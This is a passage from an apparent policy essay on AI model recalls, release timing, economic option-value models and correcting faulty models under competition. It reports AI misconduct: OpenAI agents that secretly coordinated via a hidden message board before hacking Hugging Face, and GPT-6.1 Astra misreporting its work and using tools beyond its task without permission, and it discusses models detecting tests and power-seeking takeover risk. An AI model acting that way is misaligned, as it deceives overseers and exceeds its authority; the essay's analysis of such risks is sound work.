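A government with the power to recall models will sometimes use it wrongly. The Fable 5 order may have been a mistake, as the security professionals who objected to it believed. A slow procedure like the EU's leaves time to discover such a mistake, but it also leaves a dangerous model online for longer. A law could reduce this conflict by making emergency orders expire after, say, 72 hours unless the government showed a court its evidence. Under that rule, the government would have had to show a judge why Fable 5 was uniquely dangerous, or the June order would have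 lapsed the following Monday evening.

The government could also use the power against companies it dislikes, and Anthropic's experience suggests this concern is more than theoretical. After the government blacklisted the company for refusing to drop its limits on military use, the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the official record justifying the government's actions "slim". Rozenshtein considers the legal basis of the June order more plausible, but notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

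Days earlier, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The proposals differ greatly in how much protection they offer. Lieu's bill would have the Secretary judge the first appeal against the Secretary's own order. Anthropic's plan requires a judge to agree before anything is stopped, which is safer for the company. This need not be much slower, since American courts can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency.

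Disruption is harder to prevent through legal drafting. Lieu's bill directs the Secretary to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and SB 1047 directed developers to do the same. Considering the risk helps only if a hospital or power company has a working fallback, which Lieu's bill does not require. Customers can also face legal risk. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they might have to keep foreign employees from using a restricted model through the company's own coding tools and automated systems.

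Repeated orders against hosted models could push users towards models that no one can recall. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.AI released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic shut down Fable 5, and advertised it as available across borders. It also reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have other causes, such as price, because it began long before the order. But if a customer switches from Fable 5 to a private copy of GLM-5.2 for fear of another order, future safety corrections won't reach them.

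## What limited recall implies for the timing of release

A developer that can't fully recall a model has more reason to delay releasing it, but how long it should wait depends on what it can learn in the meantime. If another month of testing would expose a serious fault, it is probably worth the delay. If the fault shows up only in real use, the developer gives up a month of benefits without learning about the fault. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, starting with projects that permanently destroy natural land.

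### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, two papers showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards irreversible projects. One was by the French economist Claude Henry, and the other was *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). An owner can develop preserved land later, but can't restore land after developing it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple two-period version of the argument.

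Suppose developing a valley now earns $1 million in the first period. In the second period, the development is equally likely to be worth $10 million or to do $8 million of net damage. An analyst who works with averages values the second period at $1 million (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8). Developing now then seems to be worth $2 million and developing later only $1 million. But if the owner will know by the second period which outcome to expect, they can wait and develop only if the news is good. Waiting is then worth $5 million on average (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0), so the analyst undervalued it by $4 million. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value:

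quasi-option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E means the average over the possible outcomes in the second period. In the first term the owner chooses after learning the outcome, and in the second term before learning it. The difference is never negative, because extra information can't make the owner's best choice worse.

Waiting can still be the wrong decision. If developing now earned $5 million in the first period, it would be worth $6 million in total, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that irreversibility merely lowers a project's benefits, which still have to be weighed against its costs as usual. Defenders of open weights make a similar argument about publishing a model.

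The argument also requires the owner to learn something by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann point out that an oil company can find out whether there is oil under the seabed only by drilling, which strengthens the case for at least some drilling. A biologist, by contrast, can study the medicinal plants in a forest without anybody cutting it down. They think most environmental questions are like the forest. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

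### How quickly to adopt AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back. In one of the paper's examples, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after discovering that chatbots harm learning. Society in the model starts with an estimate of the chance of disaster and lowers it as time passes without one.

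In one worked example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half of the sectors that adopt the technology cannot switch back, much as if a recall had a reach of 50%. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and take about 40 years to reach all of them. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the best policy takes almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and more of its benefits lie far in the future, so delaying adoption now gives up relatively little. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

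These figures depend heavily on the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover a harm only by using AI, and that more use makes discovery more likely.

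Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, has a 30% chance of also doing harm of 5 per period, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Adopting it loses 0.5 per period on average (1 − 0.3 × 5), so nobody should adopt it if they would learn nothing from doing so. But full adoption in the first period would reveal whether it is harmful. If people can then stop using a harmful AI, the second period is worth 0.63 on average (0.9 × 0.7 × 1), which outweighs the first period's loss. If they can't stop, adoption loses 0.95 on average over the two periods.

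Gans works out how the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. "Optimists" here are people who, before they learn anything, expect the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By laboratory tests, without using it | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

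Laboratory tests work well for harms that don't depend on how people react. Before release, a developer can find out whether a model explains how to make a poison, but it is harder to test how students will behave once they all have a chatbot. OpenAI's tests also missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may expand a technology in each period. A regulator might let a company offer a model to 10,000 people in the first month, then raise the cap to a million if nothing goes wrong and leave it unchanged if something does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the right adaptive limit gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how little it cares about harm to others. It is also the only policy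 with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

Their model treats all expansion as irreversible, which is too pessimistic for hosted models, since the host can also reduce use. But once a model's weights are public, a regulator can't hold the number of users at 10,000, so the speed limit has to apply before publication. Staged and tiered release policies try to do this.

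### A worked example

This invented example shows how a recall's reach affects whether a developer should wait before releasing a model. The model brings benefit *b* in each period of use. With probability *p* it is flawed, in which case it also does harm *h* in each period. If the developer waits one period, it is certain to discover any flaw and won't release a flawed model. If it releases the model now, it discovers any flaw after one period of use and recalls the model. The recall has reach *r*, so a share 1 − *r* of the use continues for the remaining *T* periods.

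In the first period, releasing now brings *b* − *ph* on average, while waiting brings nothing. If the model is sound, both choices bring the same benefit in the remaining periods, so these cancel out. If it is flawed, the developer that waited has nothing in use, while the other still has the copies its recall missed. On average these add *pT*(1 − *r*)(*b* − *h*), which is negative when the harm exceeds the benefit. Releasing now is therefore better if

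*b* − *ph* + *pT*(1 − *r*)(*b* − *h*) > 0

or, rearranged,

*b*[1 + *pT*(1 − *r*)] > *ph*[1 + *T*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a flaw, ten periods remain, and a recall would reach everyone. Releasing now is then better than waiting as long as the harm is less than 10 times the benefit. That limit falls to 3.25 times if the recall reaches 70%, and to 1.8 times with no recall. The last few percentage points of reach matter most, since dropping from 100% to 90% nearly halves the limit, from 10 to 5.5 times the benefit.

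In practice, waiting often fails to reveal a flaw. If it reveals the flaw only half the time, then the other half of the time the developer releases the flawed model one period late and discovers the flaw in use. If waiting never reveals the flaw, it only delays the benefit and the harm, so the serious alternative to releasing now is never to release. The table gives the largest harm, as a multiple of the benefit, at which releasing now is still the best choice.

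| Chance that waiting reveals the flaw | Reach 100% | Reach 70% | Reach 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 3.25 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 19 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 100 | 26 | 10 |

The case for waiting weakens a great deal as developers learn less from it. A developer that has run every useful test gains little by delaying release another month, unless it intends never to release the model. The reach of a recall still matters in every row, however. Even when waiting reveals nothing, a developer with a complete recall can tolerate ten times as much harm as one with no recall.

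The example optimistically assumes that the developer discovers the flaw after one period of use. If discovery takes three periods, the limit falls from 10 to 4 in the case where the recall reaches every copy and waiting is fully informative. Slow detection can therefore do about as much damage as a recall that misses many copies. The example also assumes that harm grows steadily with use, so it applies poorly to a model that could help with one enormous attack.

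OpenAI seems to have reasoned this way in July 2025, when it postponed the open-weight model it later published as gpt-oss. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), the company wanted more time to test high-risk areas, and its research head, Aidan Clark, said "this one can't be deprecated". OpenAI had been less cautious with the GPT-4o update, which it could roll back.

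### Whether slow progress leaves time to fix mistakes

People who expect AI to progress slowly often argue that this leaves time to notice mistakes and fix them. That is true up to a point, but the number of usable chances depends on how long each correction takes as well as on the calendar:

usable chances = time available ÷ (time to notice + time to decide + time to repair)

Suppose that in 24 months AI models will be capable enough for a single fault to do irreparable damage. If developers take five months to notice a fault, one to decide what to do and two to repair it and distribute the repair, they have three chances to learn from mistakes before then. If progress were half as fast, they would have 48 months and six chances. They would also have six chances if progress stayed at its original pace but they noticed faults in one month instead of five, so in this example better monitoring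 helps as much as two extra years.

In practice, detection times have ranged from days to months. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within about three days. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about, before they hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said afterwards that it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work, and it expanded its monitoring. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, considered that kind of monitoring elementary.

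If a fault takes months to notice, later models can inherit it before anyone finds it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, added two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned another version for October. If GPT-6 Astra had a fault that took three months to discover, and its successors inherited it, OpenAI would have had several faulty models to correct.

More chances to correct a model don't help with copies that no correction can reach. Corrections mostly miss the same copies each time, such as those on private machines, so if each of three corrections reached 70% of copies, close to 30% would remain faulty. If each reached a new random 70% instead, only 2.7% would remain faulty (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Slow progress also gives users longer to become dependent on a faulty model, as Collingridge would predict.

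Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that slower expansion also gives people time to prepare for harms they can't prevent, for example by developing vaccines or passing laws. Developers could likewise repair software before attackers get a capable model. This benefit doesn't depend on recalling a model, but someone has to do the work while there is time.

### Correction in the argument about power-seeking AI

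The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely people are to correct dangerous AI in time in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. It gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power (65%).
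2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

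Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Correction matters most at the fifth step. The 40% estimate there implies that people would probably regain control even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. The total would be about 13% if correction never worked at that step, and about 1.3% if it worked nine times out of ten.

Carlsmith expects weaker systems to fail in smaller ways first, which would give people a warning and a strong reason to respond. But the warnings may come too late if progress is fast. A system may behave well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. Developers may train away the behaviour they can see without fixing its cause. And if many organisations can run dangerous systems, it isn't enough for most of them to be careful.

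Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people won't trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a badly designed system should fail early, when less is at stake. They also warn that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligent AI would make matters worse.

Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, separates two claims that are easy to misread in their essay as a single claim that slow progress will keep us safe. They expect AI to change the job market slowly because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Their hopes about misuse depend instead on defences that people have to build. The distinction matters because a hospital may take years to adopt a model that a criminal can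 download on the day it is released.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, as Gans notes, but a product can have many users without doing much of a country's work.

The OpenAI agents' behaviour gives each side some support. People discovered it before it led to a catastrophe, and the company paused training for two weeks, which is the kind of response Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the agents had been cooperating unnoticed for months, so no one caught this failure early. The argument that bad systems fail early also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether the stakes are low or high, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

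### How competition shortens each step

Competition leaves less time for every part of a correction. A company racing to release its next model has less time to watch the current one, so it may miss faults. It also has to decide faster whether a fault is serious, and it loses customers if it decides the fault is serious. It may then settle for a quick filter instead of retraining the model, or skip some tests of the repair. Shorter steps seem to create more chances to correct mistakes only if the company does the same work faster, because leaving work out leads to more failed corrections.

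OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to this pressure in August 2026. OpenAI delayed its model Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, which may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its model work, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

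Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026. In explaining the change, it raised the problem of one developer pausing alone, which also discourages companies from withdrawing faulty models. OpenAI's delay shows that a company can still slow down without waiting for its main rival, but the delay was short, and GPT-6 Astra came out the following month.

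### Stopping before release: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because internal tests had shown that it fell short of the company's safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the faults, citing an interview that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave to The Wall Street Journal. The model did not follow instructions closely enough, misled people about what it had and hadn't done during a task, and used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission.

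These faults could have been hard to correct after release. OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so customers would probably have given it long tasks and checked its work less often. A model that conceals what it has done also makes its faults harder to notice. Cancelling the release kept the model from every customer, including those who would have pinned the version or reached it through a reseller, and nobody had come to depend on it.

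Customers also lost fairly little from the cancellation, because they still had GPT-6 Astra and missed only the improvement that the new model would have brought. In the worked example, the benefit *b* should therefore be the value of that improvement, not the whole value of the model. If GPT-6.1 Astra was 10% more useful than its predecessor, a harm of 10 times *b* is only as large as the predecessor's whole value. This strengthens the case for waiting whenever a good older model is available, which is usually the case for a leading developer. The company itself may see the loss differently, because a small improvement can decide which company's model customers choose.

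OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company under heavy competitive pressure can hold back a model when its tests find a serious fault. It provides no evidence about how often tests miss such faults, since a model that successfully deceived its testers would have been released. The weights remained on OpenAI's servers after the cancellation, and an unreleased model can still do harm if someone steals it or if the company's staff give it access to outside systems during testing.
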